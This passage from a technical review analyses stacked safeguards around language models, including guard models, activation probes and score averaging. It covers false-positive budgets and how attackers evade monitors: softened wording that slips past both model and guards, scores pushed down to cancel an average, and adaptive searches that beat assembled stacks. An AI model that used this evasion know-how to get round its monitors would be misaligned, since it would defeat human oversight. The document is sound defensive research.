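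This is why the thresholds and the rule for combining flags have to fit together. When two layers each have a 0.5% false-positive rate, a request that only one of them flags is about 45 times as common among harmful requests as among harmless ones, so one flag should be enough to refuse it. At 10% each, such a request is about twice as common among harmless requests as among harmful ones, so the system should refuse only when both layers flag it.

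Combining votes from layers with fixed thresholds doesn't always work better than using the strongest layer alone. Zeng, Ren and Wu (2021), in *Low-complexity Distributed Detection with One-bit Memory Under Neyman-Pearson Criterion*, measure a detector's strength by its odds ratio, the odds of a flag on a real event divided by the odds of a false alarm. If the strongest detector's odds ratio is at least as high as the product of all the others', no combination of votes beats that detector at its own false-alarm rate. With two detectors, this condition always holds. A developer who has two layers with false-positive rates fixed at 1% each and a total budget of 1% therefore can't beat the stronger layer by combining votes, and has to move the thresholds or use the layers' scores to do better.

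If three equally accurate layers each keep a 1% false-positive rate and all their errors are independent, a system that blocks a request when at least two layers flag it catches 84.3% of harmful requests and blocks only 0.03% of harmless ones.

Most of these results depend on independence between detectors. *Optimal data fusion of correlated local decisions in multiple sensor detection systems* (1992) extended Chair and Varshney's rule to correlated decisions, but using the extended rule requires knowing the correlations among all groups of detectors, not just pairs. Finding the best thresholds as well is much harder. Zeng and colleagues note that without independence the problem is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known. Developers of real safeguards will usually have to test combinations on data instead of calculating the best one.

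Safeguards around a language model often run in the same data centre, so they can send a score almost as easily as a yes or no, which is an advantage over the old radar networks. Kallas notes that combining more detailed information generally works better than combining votes. The model's own refusals have no score, but a weighted vote can still include them.

### What an attacker changes

These comparisons assume that harmful requests arrive with a fixed distribution of scores. An attacker can change that distribution, and the rules differ greatly in how well they hold up. Suppose an attacker learns to make harmful requests look exactly like harmless ones to one layer, without affecting the others:

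| Rule | Two layers, none fooled | Two layers, one fooled | Three layers, none fooled | Three layers, one fooled |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Any layer | 88.8% | 66.6% | 94.2% | 85.1% |
| At least two of three | – | – | 98.4% | 86.3% |
| All layers | 91.6% | 9.6% | 96.0% | 21.0% |
| Score averaging | 97.2% | 41.9% | 99.8% | 87.2% |

If the system blocks only when both layers flag, an attacker can get through by evading whichever layer is easier, so adding a layer may even help the attacker. Blocking when any layer flags loses the most recall to the shared false-positive budget, but it keeps most of the remaining recall under attack because the attacker has to evade every layer.

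Averaging with two layers falls in between, and an attacker may be able to do worse damage. If a prompt pushes one layer's average score as far below the harmless average as harmful requests normally score above it, the two layers' scores cancel out, and averaging catches only 1% of these requests, the same share as it flags of harmless ones. The any-layer rule still catches about two thirds. A developer can reduce this risk by limiting how far one low score can pull down the average, but the system will then catch somewhat fewer ordinary harmful requests.

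Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, apply earlier research on backup systems to computer security. They warn that a set of redundant servers can turn into a chain in which compromising one brings down the whole system. The both-must-flag rule has this weakness by design. The any-layer rule avoids it only if no single technique beats all the layers. Alotaibi and Ahmed cite research by Biggio and colleagues, which found that an attacker who exploits a property shared by combined classifiers can defeat the whole system with the effort needed to defeat one.

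Littlewood and Strigini also explain why misses tend to overlap even if the layers don't influence each other. Some attacks are hard for everyone. If θ_A(x) and θ_B(x) are the chances that two detectors miss a particular attack x, and their errors on that attack are independent, the share of all attacks that both miss is

Q_A Q_B + cov(θ_A, θ_B),

where Q_A and Q_B are the average miss rates and the covariance measures how far the same attacks are hard for both. Suppose half of all attacks are of type 1 and half of type 2, and each detector misses 10% of type 1 and 60% of type 2. Each misses 35% on average, so multiplying the averages suggests that both miss about 12%. The correct figure is 18.5%, because both miss 36% of type 2.

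If the second detector instead has the opposite strengths, missing 60% of type 1 attacks and 10% of type 2, its average miss rate is the same, but the pair misses only 6% of each type. Littlewood and Strigini therefore advise measuring detectors separately on each type of attack, and they note that the two best detectors don't necessarily make the best pair.

The difference grows when attackers choose what to send. If both detectors have the same weakness, attackers can switch entirely to type 2 and get 36% of their attempts through, but switching doesn't help them if the detectors have opposite weaknesses.

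## Tests of stacked monitors at a fixed false-positive rate

Alotaibi and Ahmed set each layer's threshold separately and didn't limit the stack's total false-positive rate, so their experiment can't show whether a stack beats its best layer at the same rate. Two other experiments hold the total fixed. Karne ran seven monitors on softly worded harmful requests and found that no pair using the any-layer rule beat the best single monitor. Cunningham and colleagues averaged the scores of a probe and a classifier and found that the pair stopped more jailbreaks than either did alone. These two results conflict less than they seem to, because the second experiment combined its layers differently and used two of nearly equal strength.

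### One request in three wordings

Karne took 647 harmful requests from three public benchmarks and used a language model to write an indirect, a direct and a blunt version of each. In an example from his instructions to the model, the blunt version demands a foolproof plan to rob an elderly woman and get away with it. The direct version asks how to take her money without her realising, and the indirect one asks how a character in a story might do it. Two people checked a sample of 100 requests and judged that the meaning had stayed the same in 97% and 100% of them. They often disagreed with the intended order of the direct and blunt versions, but usually agreed on which version was the indirect one.

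Karne then sent every version eight times to Gemma-4-31B-IT, an open-weight model from Google, and counted a request as answered if at least one of the eight responses gave harmful help. Gemma answered 12 of the 647 blunt requests, 71 of the direct ones and 340 of the indirect ones. His main test set is the 344 requests that Gemma refused all eight times in their blunt wording but answered in a softer one.

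Softening a request might make what it asks for milder, in which case Gemma would be right to answer it. To check, Karne had the answers graded against the original requests instead of the softened ones. Two automated graders agreed that Gemma gave at least one harmful answer to 297 of the 344 requests. Human graders were harsher, rating nearly all of the 200 answers they read as harmful.

### Why only answered requests count

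Standard tests count every flag on a harmful request as a success, even if the model would have refused the request by itself. This can make a monitor look more useful than it is. In Karne's test, Llama Guard 3 flagged 94% of the blunt requests, but Gemma answered only 12 of them, and Llama Guard 3 missed half of those. It also missed 321 of the 344 softened requests that Gemma answered.

Counting this way makes a monitor's result depend on the model it protects. Karne repeated the test of single guards with a second model, Qwen3-32B, which answered 482 of the indirect requests. The test set for that model grew to 470 requests, and the best guard missed 195 of them. He reports results for combinations of monitors only for Gemma.

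The rule of one harmful answer in eight also makes the model look less safe than it would to someone who asks only once. The rule is reasonable for an attacker who can easily keep trying.

### Seven monitors by themselves

Four of the seven monitors are text guards, separate language models that read the request. The other three use Gemma's activations. The linear probe reads them at the last token of the request, while the attention probe learns which tokens to give more weight. Latent Guard needs no training. It checks whether a request's activations are closer to the average for 100 harmful prompts or for 100 harmless ones. None of the seven monitors reads Gemma's answer.

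Karne set each monitor's threshold to flag 1% of WildChat and kept it the same for all three wordings. The last column comes from a separate run with stricter thresholds.

| Monitor | Blunt requests flagged | Indirect requests flagged | Missed of 344, at 1% false positives | Missed of 344, at 0.5% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 76% | 59% | 153 | 238 |
| WildGuard | 99% | 54% | 177 | 221 |
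| Qwen3Guard | 99% | 40% | 245 | 302 |
| Attention probe | 99% | 45% | 259 | 297 |
| Latent Guard | 87% | 44% | 261 | 278 |
| Linear probe | 94% | 43% | 270 | 319 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 94% | 15% | 321 | 330 |

gpt-oss-safeguard catches the fewest blunt requests but does best on the requests that matter, though its result is the least certain. Its scores cluster so close to the maximum that random variation decides some verdicts, and between 17% and 25% of requests got a different verdict when Karne ran it again. The figure of 153 misses comes from a majority vote over three runs. In the run behind the last column, it missed 162 at a false-positive rate of 1%.

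Karne also reports that "loosening the threshold", by which he means making the monitor flag more, "does not close the gap" between refused and answered requests. At a false-positive rate of 10%, the four text guards still missed more than a third of the 344 on average, and all seven monitors caught a larger share of the requests Gemma refused than of those it answered. WildGuard missed only 39, but few products could tolerate flagging a tenth of harmless requests.

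### Two monitors with 1% between them

The best pair under the any-layer rule combines the two best monitors, gpt-oss-safeguard and WildGuard.

| Monitors | Harmless prompts flagged | Missed of 344 |
|---|---:|---:|
| gpt-oss-safeguard alone | 1% | 153 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard alone, flagging more | 1.8% | 116 |
| Best pair, each monitor at 1% | 1.8% | 108 |
| Best pair, loosened to share 1% | 1% | 163 |
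| Best pair, loosened to share 1%, if misses were independent | 1% | 149 |
| All seven, loosened to share 1% | 1% | 184 |
| Best pair, averaging ranks instead | 1% | 133 |

Adding WildGuard at its usual threshold to gpt-oss-safeguard cuts the misses from 153 to 108, but it also raises the share of harmless prompts flagged to 1.8%. At that same false-positive rate, gpt-oss-safeguard alone misses 116. So about 37 of the 45 extra catches come from the higher false-positive rate, and only about 8 come from the second monitor.

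When both monitors are loosened until the pair flags 1% in total, the pair misses 163 (95% confidence interval 145 to 180). That isn't clearly worse than the best single monitor, and it is nearly the same as the 162 from the other run. The second monitor therefore adds no measurable benefit, though it has to run on every request.

The shared false-positive budget explains more of the loss than overlapping misses do, whichever is counted first. If the two monitors kept their 1% thresholds and their misses were independent, the pair would miss about 79 requests (177 × 153 / 344), 74 fewer than the best single monitor. Loosening both thresholds to fit the shared budget raises the number of misses to 149, which removes 70 of that 74-request gain. Overlap then adds another 14 misses. If overlap is counted first, it accounts for 29 of the extra misses and the budget for 55.

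Keeping the pair within the false-positive budget lowers recall so much because many softened requests score only just above the original thresholds. In the invented example of two equally strong layers, halving the false-positive rate lowered each layer's recall from 75% to 66.5%. On Karne's 344 requests, it lowers WildGuard's recall from 49% to 36% and gpt-oss-safeguard's from 56% to 31%. At the stricter setting, gpt-oss-safeguard misses 238 requests. WildGuard would have to catch 85 of those, or 36%, to bring the total down to the 153 that gpt-oss-safeguard misses alone at the looser setting. WildGuard catches about 36% of the whole set, so the pair would barely match gpt-oss-safeguard alone if their misses were independent, and any tendency to miss the same requests would make the pair worse.

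Using all seven monitors requires even stricter thresholds. At such a setting, each monitor alone would probably miss well over 200 of the 344 requests, so the monitors do catch some requests that others miss. Together, they still miss 31 more requests than gpt-oss-safeguard does alone with the whole false-positive budget.

A developer who sets thresholds on the wrong set of harmless prompts could lose more protection than the best second monitor would add. When Karne set the thresholds on LMSYS-Chat-1M instead of WildChat, again at a 1% false-positive rate, gpt-oss-safeguard missed 270 of the 344 instead of 162, and WildGuard missed 258 instead of 177.

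### Independent misses from weak monitors

Karne reports that 15 of the 21 possible pairs missed requests together more often than independence would predict. The excess was never large, peaking at 23 requests for WildGuard and Qwen3Guard.

When gpt-oss-safeguard was paired with any monitor except WildGuard, the number of missed requests was within 3 of the prediction for independent misses. These five pairs were as diverse as the usual argument for stacking assumes, yet each missed more requests (190 to 218) than gpt-oss-safeguard did alone. At its strict threshold, the second monitor caught too few extra requests to make up for those gpt-oss-safeguard missed by giving up half the false-positive budget.

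Low overlap can also be a sign of poor monitors. *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity* (2026) compared 24 monitors that look for backdoors and found that more skilled monitors agreed more with the others. They agree because they find the same real backdoors, while poor monitors make errors in different places, partly at random. A monitor that flagged requests by coin toss would be useless, even though its errors would be independent of every other monitor's. Although gpt-oss-safeguard is the best of the seven monitors, some of its apparent independence may come from its unstable verdicts.

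How the monitors work doesn't predict how many misses they share well either. WildGuard reads text, but it shares about as many misses with the three activation monitors as they share with one another. Each pair shares 14 to 19 more than expected if their misses were independent. Training data may be the reason, because Karne built all three activation monitors from prompts in WildGuardMix, a dataset from the team that made WildGuard. A developer who wants layers that miss different things may gain more from different training data than from a different mechanism, though six pairs are too few to establish this.

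### When averaging helps

Karne also tried a form of score averaging on pairs of monitors. He converted each monitor's score into its rank among the scores for the 10,000 harmless WildChat prompts, averaged the two ranks and set one threshold on the result. Of the 21 pairs, only gpt-oss-safeguard with WildGuard beat the best single monitor, missing 133 requests instead of 153. Some of that 13% drop may be luck, since it is the best result from 21 pairs.

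"One pair of 21" is a harsh summary because it compares every pair, even two weak monitors, with the strongest of all seven. Comparing each pair with the better of its own two members is more useful. By that standard, averaging helped seven pairs. The members of each of these pairs differed by at most 25 in how many requests they missed alone. For example, the linear probe missed 270 and the attention probe 259, but averaging the two reduced the misses to 232. In all fourteen other pairs, the difference was at least 51 and averaging did worse than the better member.

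Under the any-layer rule, only one pair missed fewer requests than the better of its two monitors did alone. The attention probe with Latent Guard missed 250, compared with 259 for the probe alone.

The fourteen failures don't show that unequal monitors can't be combined. Karne gave both monitors equal weight, which is appropriate under the theory of score averaging only when they are equally strong. Using ranks also loses information at the top of the scale, where it matters most. A monitor may score one request much higher than another, but if both score higher than nearly all harmless prompts, their ranks are almost the same.

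With two independent monitors and a 1% false-positive budget, a request's average percentile rank has to be above about 93 for the pair to flag it. If a weak monitor ranks a request below about the 86th percentile, the pair can't flag it, however high the other monitor ranks it. Llama Guard 3 ranked most of the 344 requests below the 90th percentile, and with averaging, each of its six pairs missed between 296 and 307 of them. Averaging with suitable weights, or averaging scores that don't flatten out at the top, might have done better.

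### Bluntness read as harm

Karne argues that the monitors and the model share a weakness because they all treat blunt wording as a sign of harm. As the wording became blunter, every monitor flagged more requests and Gemma refused more of them, though what the user wanted stayed the same. Softening a request therefore weakens several layers at once, even if nobody is trying to evade them.

To see why the activation monitors have the same problem, Karne measured how harmful each request looked in Gemma's activations. His scale was based on the average difference between activations for harmful and harmless prompts, measured in standard deviations of the harmless prompts. Softening the 344 requests lowered their scores by an average of 3.8 standard deviations. The requests that Gemma answered averaged between 1.2 and 1.5, and those it refused averaged between 3.1 and 4.9. Latent Guard's threshold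 on this scale is 2.1, so it mostly catches requests that Gemma refuses.

This result casts some doubt on one of Anthropic's reasons for using probes. *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* argues that an attacker can manipulate a model's final output much more easily than its internal representations. In Gemma, a polite paraphrase alone considerably changed the internal representation. Anthropic's probes use different training data and protect different models, so they may be harder to evade, but reading activations does not in itself protect a model if its internal representation of the request is wrong.

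Karne also intervened directly in one guard, Qwen3Guard. Using half of the requests, he calculated how its activations changed on average from the indirect to the blunt version. He then added that change to its activations for the indirect versions of the other half, without changing the text. Of those that Gemma answers, the guard flagged 26% before the intervention, 57% with a fifth of the change added, 91% with half, and 100% with the full change. Random changes of the same size left the rate at 26% to 28%.

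A change calculated from blunt and indirect versions of harmless prompts worked nearly as well, raising the rate to 96%. So the guard can treat a request as more harmful just because the request produces activations like those of a blunt one. Karne treats this single experiment on one guard as consistent with his explanation, not as proof of it.

Bluntness can't be the whole explanation, because the five nearly independent pairs also include monitors that flag more as the wording gets blunter. Two monitors can both be worse at catching indirect requests and still flag different ones.

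### A probe and a classifier that do better together

Cunningham and colleagues tested combinations on about 7,000 exchanges in which people tried to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. None came from testers whose attempts had gone into the classifiers' training data. An attack counted as successful if the answer was harmful and the system didn't flag it at any point while the model was writing. As in Karne's test, a request the model refused didn't count as a miss.

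They compared a probe on Claude Sonnet 4's activations with two separate classifiers. The larger one was a fine-tuned version of Claude Haiku 4.5, and the smaller one was about a third of its size. They set every system, whether a single classifier or a pair, to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, which makes this a test at a fixed false-positive rate. For each pair they combined the two scores, z₁ and z₂, into

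z = αz₁ + (1 − α)z₂.

By itself, the probe let about 1.4% of attacks succeed, which was better than the smaller classifier and almost as good as the larger one. Averaging the probe's scores with the larger classifier's gave the best result, substantially better than either alone. Averaging the two classifiers' scores helped only modestly, though it used more compute.

The researchers chose the mixing weight α for each pair on the test data, which favours the pairs. At the two extremes of α, the combined score is one member's score, so the best α can't make a pair look worse than its better member. A small improvement, such as that of the two classifiers, could be partly due to this choice. The choice is less likely to explain the larger gain from combining the probe with the larger classifier, because equal weights did nearly as well for that pair.

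The probe's scores also correlated less with the larger classifier's than the smaller classifier's did, which suggests that the probe detects something the larger classifier doesn't. Noise can lower correlation too, which is the concern in *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity*, but the probe was stronger than the smaller classifier. If noise explained the difference, the probe's scores should have correlated more with the larger classifier's.

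Google DeepMind's results point in the same direction but are weaker evidence. Kramár and colleagues used a probe that escalated only uncertain requests to a language model, and the combination had a lower weighted error than either alone. However, the error bars overlap widely, and the researchers didn't hold the false-positive rate fixed.

### Why the two experiments differ

The rule for combining layers explains part of the difference. Karne's clearest negative results are for the any-layer rule, which Cunningham and colleagues don't report for this test. When he averaged the scores of two monitors of similar strength, the average beat both monitors in all seven pairs. Anthropic's probe and larger classifier were also of similar strength, so their success fits this pattern. Together, the experiments support averaging the scores of evenly matched monitors, but they don't support letting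 either one block a request by itself.

The quality of each monitor also matters, because a monitor is worth adding only if it has strong recall at a tight threshold. Cunningham and colleagues trained their probe and classifiers to enforce written rules about a few kinds of weapons. Karne's guards cover many kinds of harm, and he trained his two probes on only 3,000 general prompts. Each of his probes missed at least three quarters of the 344 requests at a false-positive rate of 1%, while Anthropic's missed about 1.4% of attacks at a rate of 0.1%. The tests are too different for a direct comparison, since Karne picked requests that his model answers.

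Another advantage of Anthropic's monitors was that they also read the answer. A question about a character in a novel can sound innocent, but a useful answer to it contains the dangerous details. Karne's seven monitors read only the request. A layer that reads answers might catch many of the requests they miss, and is probably the most important kind of diversity missing from his experiment. Such a layer wouldn't help if the attacker also got the model to disguise the answer.

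Neither experiment uses attacks adapted to the combination it tests. Karne's rewriter never received the monitors' verdicts, and Anthropic's testers had written their prompts before the researchers combined the probe with the classifier. The results show how well each pair detects an existing collection of attacks, but give little evidence of how well it would detect prompts from someone who studies the pair and looks for a way past both monitors.

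The fixed false-positive rate is measured on WildChat, where few users ask about virology or toxicology, so it is weak evidence of how many extra false alarms the probe raises on scientific requests. Two systems that both refuse 0.1% of WildChat could refuse a biologist's harmless requests at very different rates. Cunningham and colleagues don't report how often the averaged pair flags harmless scientific requests.

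### Retraining one guard instead

Since stacking gained so little, Karne tried to remove the blind spot by retraining Qwen3Guard. He used 450 of the 647 requests for training and kept the other 197 for testing. After each round of training, he reset the threshold to flag 1% of WildChat, so the versions can be compared at the same false-positive rate.

The table shows recall on the 105 test requests that Gemma answers in their indirect wording. It also shows false positives on harmless prompts in indirect wording and on XSTest, a set of 250 harmless prompts that contain alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. Both kinds of false positives mostly don't show up in WildChat. The last column is average recall on 24 other sets of harmful requests.

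| Training data | Recall, indirect requests | Flagged, indirect harmless prompts | Flagged, XSTest | Recall, other test sets |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None (the original guard) | 24% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 44% |
| Harmful requests in their original wording, ordinary harmless prompts | 42% | 0.2% | 13.7% | 46% |
| The same, plus OR-Bench | 4% | 0.0% | 9.6% | 33% |
| Harmful requests in three wordings, ordinary harmless prompts | 98% | 16.1% | 11.2% | 64% |
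| Harmful and harmless requests in three wordings | 89% | 1.1% | 9.4% | 55% |
| The same, plus OR-Bench | 91% | about 2% | 8.3% | 44% |
| Harmful and harmless requests in three wordings, plus harmless ones with alarming words and a penalty for changing harmless scores | 88% | 1.1% | 4.8% | 52% |

Training the guard on harmful requests in all three wordings raised recall to 98%, but the guard also learned to associate indirect wording with harm and flagged 16% of harmless prompts written that way. When Karne added harmless requests in three wordings to the training data, that false-positive rate fell to 1.1% and recall fell to 89%. When he repeated the main steps with Llama Guard 3, recall rose from 5% to 91%.

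Training on harmless prompts that look harmful, the obvious remedy for a guard that flags too much, can also make the guard miss harmful prompts. Karne added 1,350 such prompts from OR-Bench, labelled as safe, to the training data for the version with 42% recall. The guard then flagged fewer harmless prompts on every measure in the table, but its recall fell to 4%. A developer who looked only at false refusals would have counted this as a success. OR-Bench prompts are indirect and close to harmful subjects. The guard apparently learned to treat such wording as safe, and much of the harmful test set is worded the same way.

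Training the guard with OR-Bench was far worse than moving its threshold. The original guard's recall dropped to 8% only when its false-positive rate on WildChat was halved from 1% to 0.5%. The version trained with OR-Bench had a recall below 8% even at a 1% false-positive rate.

Adding OR-Bench to the training data of the guard trained on both harmful and harmless requests in three wordings did damage that was easier to overlook, because recall on the indirect requests stayed about the same, at 91%. Recall on the other 24 test sets fell from 55% to 44%, which erased the gain from retraining. On requests that use persuasion, such as claiming an expert's endorsement, recall fell from 36% to below 4%.

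Retraining with both labels improved protection much more than any stack. The retrained guard missed about 6% of the requests in the test portion of the 344, compared with 78% before. This overstates the improvement, because the same rewriter produced the training and test requests. On other test sets, the improvement was only 11 percentage points. The retrained guard also flagged 9.4% of XSTest, compared with 0.4% before. Adding harmless examples with alarming words and a penalty for changing the scores of harmless prompts roughly halved that figure, but cut recall on persuasive requests from 36% to 23%.

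A better guard also changes whether a second one is worth adding. The original Qwen3Guard catches 8% of the indirect requests at a false-positive rate of 0.5% and 24% at 1%. Two guards like it, each set to 0.5%, could catch at most 16% together, even if they never flagged the same request, so a single guard set to 1% does better.

The guard retrained with both labels still catches 81% at a 0.5% false-positive rate. Two guards that strong would together catch 96% if their misses were independent, compared with 89% for one guard at the same overall false-positive rate. The pair would catch more than the single guard as long as the correlation between their misses was below about 0.48. Karne didn't test such a pair. If a developer trained both guards on the same rewritten requests, their misses might well be more correlated than that.

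## How assembled stacks hold up against adaptive attacks

An adaptive attacker changes the attack in response to what the safeguards block, so tests on prompts written in advance can overstate how well a stack protects a model. Two layers that miss different requests on a test set can still both miss the same request from an attacker who studies them.

### Why a fixed test set can mislead

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, got close to the result that people who recommend stacking hope for. The study tested safeguards on 560 actions by AI agents that should never run, such as deleting a production database. A set of fixed text rules missed 13.4% of them and a language model acting as judge missed 10.5%. If these misses were independent, both layers would miss 1.4%, and in the test they missed 1.3%. Two language-model judges did much worse. Each missed 10.5% alone, and together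 they missed 5.2%, almost five times what independence predicts. (These figures count a referral to a human as a catch.)

Nobody wrote those actions to get past the rules, but an attacker who knows the rules can phrase an action so that none of them matches. If this doesn't change the judge's verdicts, the pair misses 10.5% of dangerous actions, about eight times the rate in the test. Yang warns developers not to treat the result as protection against an attack aimed at what both layers miss. Even without an attacker, the rules missed 52.9% of the dangerous actions in a collection from areas they weren't written for.

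*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* compared attacks on one classifier with attacks on two at once. An attack on one classifier also fooled a related one in only 2 of 28 eligible cases. When the attack targeted both, it brought both scores below 0.5 on 46% of the prompts that both had originally scored as unsafe.

The same caution applies to tests of whole stacks. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, Luo and Han (2026) tried many combinations of 15 defences and found that the best ones clearly beat single defences. Adding PromptGuard, a very small classifier, to WildGuard raised the average reduction in attack success from 79.9% to 86.7%, with no further loss in the quality of ordinary answers. The strongest combination reached 97.4%. But Luo and Han chose attacks that had succeeded against unprotected models, and they acknowledge that this may leave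 out attacks aimed at particular defences. They also didn't hold the false-positive rate fixed. On one newer model, PromptGuard with WildGuard refused 1.2% of the harmless XSTest prompts, while the strongest combination refused 7.6%.

In *STACK* (2026), classifiers cut attack success to 0% on a set of requests for catastrophic misuse, but an attack designed for the whole pipeline succeeded 71% of the time.

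### Three measures of shared failure

Alotaibi and Ahmed argue that people who say two safeguards "fail together" may mean any of three things:

| Measure | What the researcher tests | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Shared goals | Whether an attacker can reach the same harmful goals past each layer, with different prompts for each | Whether any one prompt gets past both |
| Shared prompts | Whether two layers both miss the same prompt | Whether an attacker can find more such prompts by looking for them |
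| Assembled stack | What gets through when the attacker works against all the layers at once | Which layer is responsible |

The formula for the misses of two layers applies only to shared prompts. Suppose an attacker has two prompts that ask for instructions for a certain weapon, and each gets past one layer but the other layer would catch it. The layers share a missed goal but no missed prompts, so stacking them blocks both prompts. The attacker may still find a prompt that beats both layers, and only an attack on the assembled stack would show whether that is possible.

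To measure all three, Alotaibi and Ahmed ran automated searches for prompts that get a harmful answer from Vicuna-7B, using the same seven safeguards as in their tests of false refusals. Each search had the same 100 harmful goals and took account of the safeguard it was attacking. They ran everything three times because the searches involve chance. A longer search tried a median of 720 candidate prompts per goal, and a shorter one, which used a different method, tried 24.

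| Safeguard around the model | Plain harmful prompts blocked | Attack prompts, of 800, that got the bare model's own answer | Success of the longer search | Success of the shorter search |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | – | 800 | 74% | 22% |
| Likelihood filter | 0% | 800 | 72% | 24% |
| Token-anomaly statistic | 0% | 793 | 74% | 24% |
| Early-layer probe | 21% | 800 | 75% | 21% |
| Middle-layer probe | 89% | 770 | 73% | 21% |
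| Refusal-priming prompt | – | 3 | 75% | 7% |
| Perturbation aggregator | – | 0 | 65% | 19% |
| Guard model | 98% | 14 | 3% | 19% |

The 800 attack prompts come from one round of the longer search, with 100 from the search against each safeguard and 100 from the one against the bare model.

### Layers that never fire

Four of the seven safeguards made almost no difference to these attacks. The likelihood filter and the early-layer probe blocked none of the 800 prompts, the token-anomaly statistic blocked 7, and the middle-layer probe blocked 30. The model answered the prompts that got through exactly as it would have with no safeguard in place.

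On these prompts, the failures of the likelihood filter and the early-layer probe have a correlation of exactly 1 because, at their current thresholds, neither layer blocks any harmful answers. A failure here means that a harmful answer got out, so each layer fails on the same prompts as the model with no safeguard, and its correlation with that baseline is also 1. The correlation between the two layers therefore doesn't show that their mechanisms have the same blind spot. The filter looks for improbable text and the probe reads activations, so they might well block different prompts if their thresholds made them flag more.

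If a developer loosened any two layers until they flagged nothing, the layers would have a correlation of 1. A high correlation between loosely set layers is therefore poor evidence that they work in similar ways. Alotaibi and Ahmed recommend also running the same prompts through the model without safeguards, which reveals layers that do nothing.

These layers can still be useful against some attacks. At the same threshold, the likelihood filter blocked every prompt from a simpler attack that didn't adapt to it.

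The effect of adaptation is clearest in the middle-layer probe, which blocked 89% of plain harmful prompts but none of the 300 prompts that the search produced against it. The probe flags scores above −5.2, and the highest score among the 300 prompts was −10.5, so the threshold would have to drop by more than 5 points to catch even one. Lowering it would probably block more of the matched harmless prompts, 26% of which the probe already blocked at its existing threshold. The search could also have adapted to the new threshold.

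### Easy goals and hard goals

Among the fifteen pairs of safeguards that don't include the guard model, the longer search tended to get past both safeguards on the same goals, with correlations between 0.49 and 0.65. At first glance, this suggests that the safeguards share weaknesses.

However, two separate runs of the search against the bare model had an average correlation of 0.62, based on three estimates ranging from 0.56 to 0.66. No pair of safeguards exceeded that average by more than 0.026, which is within the range of those estimates. So the experiment gives no sign that any two of these safeguards share a weakness beyond what the model contributes.

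The likely reason is that some goals are easier to reach than others, whatever safeguards surround the model. When Alotaibi and Ahmed controlled for how often each goal succeeded against the bare model, the average correlation fell by 71%. Littlewood and Strigini had predicted this kind of overlap for computer security in general. Yang also tried to separate difficulty from shared mechanisms, and found that difficulty explained 32% to 62% of the overlap between judges, depending on the measure.

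### Six layers, seven layers and four pairs

Alotaibi and Ahmed then ran the longer search against assembled stacks. For comparison, they counted the goals for which the search had got past every member when attacking each one separately. Without attacking the stack itself, a developer could make no better estimate of how many goals would get past it.

| Stack | Expected from separate tests | Best member alone | Assembled stack |
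|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Likelihood filter and token-anomaly statistic | 65.3% | 72.0% | 72.3% |
| Both probes | 67.3% | 72.7% | 74.7% |
| Middle-layer probe and refusal-priming prompt | 67.0% | 73.0% | 75.7% |
| Token-anomaly statistic and perturbation aggregator | 59.0% | 64.7% | 65.7% |
| Six layers, without the guard model | 47.3% | 64.7% | 57.3% |
| All seven layers | 1.7% | 3.0% | 2.3% |

All figures are the share of attempts that got a harmful answer, so lower is better. None of the four pairs did better than its stronger layer alone, which is unsurprising because every pair includes at least one layer that hardly ever blocked anything.

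In the first five rows, more attacks got through than the separate tests suggested. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap to interactions between the layers, but luck in the searches could explain most of it. A single run against the bare model reaches 74% of the goals. With a correlation of 0.62 between runs, only about 67% would be reached in both of two runs, a drop of about 7 points without any layers. The likelihood filter and the token-anomaly statistic, which barely affect the attack, also show a gap of 7 points. Given the researchers' own estimate of how much goals vary in difficulty, only about half of the goals would be reached in all of six runs, close to the 47.3% "expected" for six layers.

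Testing layers separately is misleading even if they don't interact, because each additional test makes the stack look stronger, whether or not the layer being tested does anything. A developer can avoid this error by attacking the assembled stack, as Alotaibi and Ahmed recommend.

The six-layer stack let through 57.3% of attacks, compared with 64.7% for its best member, the perturbation aggregator. This is the only result in the table that suggests a real benefit from stacking, and the benefit isn't certain because the 95% confidence intervals overlap. The stack also refused 82% of the matched harmless prompts, compared with 20% for the aggregator alone. A single layer with a much stricter threshold might have done as well or better if it were allowed that many false refusals.

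When the stack includes the guard model, its protection depends almost entirely on that model. All seven layers together let through 7 of 300 attempts, and the guard alone let through 9. This difference is far too small to show that the other six layers add anything.

### A different search reverses the ranking

Results from the longer search alone would overstate the case for keeping the guard model. The shorter search got past the guard in 19% of attempts, compared with 3% for the longer search, despite trying only about a thirtieth as many prompts. The guard usually classified the longer search's prompts as jailbreak attempts, but it classified many of the shorter search's prompts as harmless.

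Alotaibi and Ahmed note that 81% of the attempts still failed against the guard. But 78% failed against the bare model too, so the guard stopped very few attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. The comparison is slightly biased against the guard, because searches against a protected model continued from prompts that the search against the bare model had found.

The refusal-priming prompt, by contrast, gave no protection against the longer search but cut the shorter search's success rate from 22% to 7%. This is a better argument for diverse layers than the results for pairs, because a developer who kept only the layer that worked best against one search would be poorly protected against the other. It doesn't settle whether the combination is worth the false refusals, because the results for assembled stacks come from the longer search and the refusal-priming prompt caused more false refusals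 than any other safeguard.

### What Llama-2 could and couldn't confirm

The researchers repeated the longer search on the chat version of Llama-2-7b, which refuses much more readily. Only about 15% of attempts succeeded against the bare model. Six layers without the guard let through 6.3%, compared with 1.3% expected from testing the layers separately and 5.3% for the refusal-priming prompt alone. The assembled stack again let through more attacks than the separate tests predicted, but the possible benefit of six layers over the best single layer did not reappear.

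Other comparisons failed because too few attacks succeeded. All seven layers together let through none of 300 attempts, but the guard alone let through only about 1%, leaving the other layers almost nothing to stop. The correlation between two runs against the bare model ranged from 0.17 to 0.50, which is too wide a range to serve as a baseline for pairs of safeguards.

The middle-layer probe was no longer inactive on this model. It blocked 514 of 800 attack prompts, but its failures still had a correlation of 0.97 with those of the bare model, because nearly all the prompts it blocked would have failed anyway. The block rate alone, almost two thirds, therefore overstates how much protection the probe added. Karne avoided this problem by counting only requests that the model answers.

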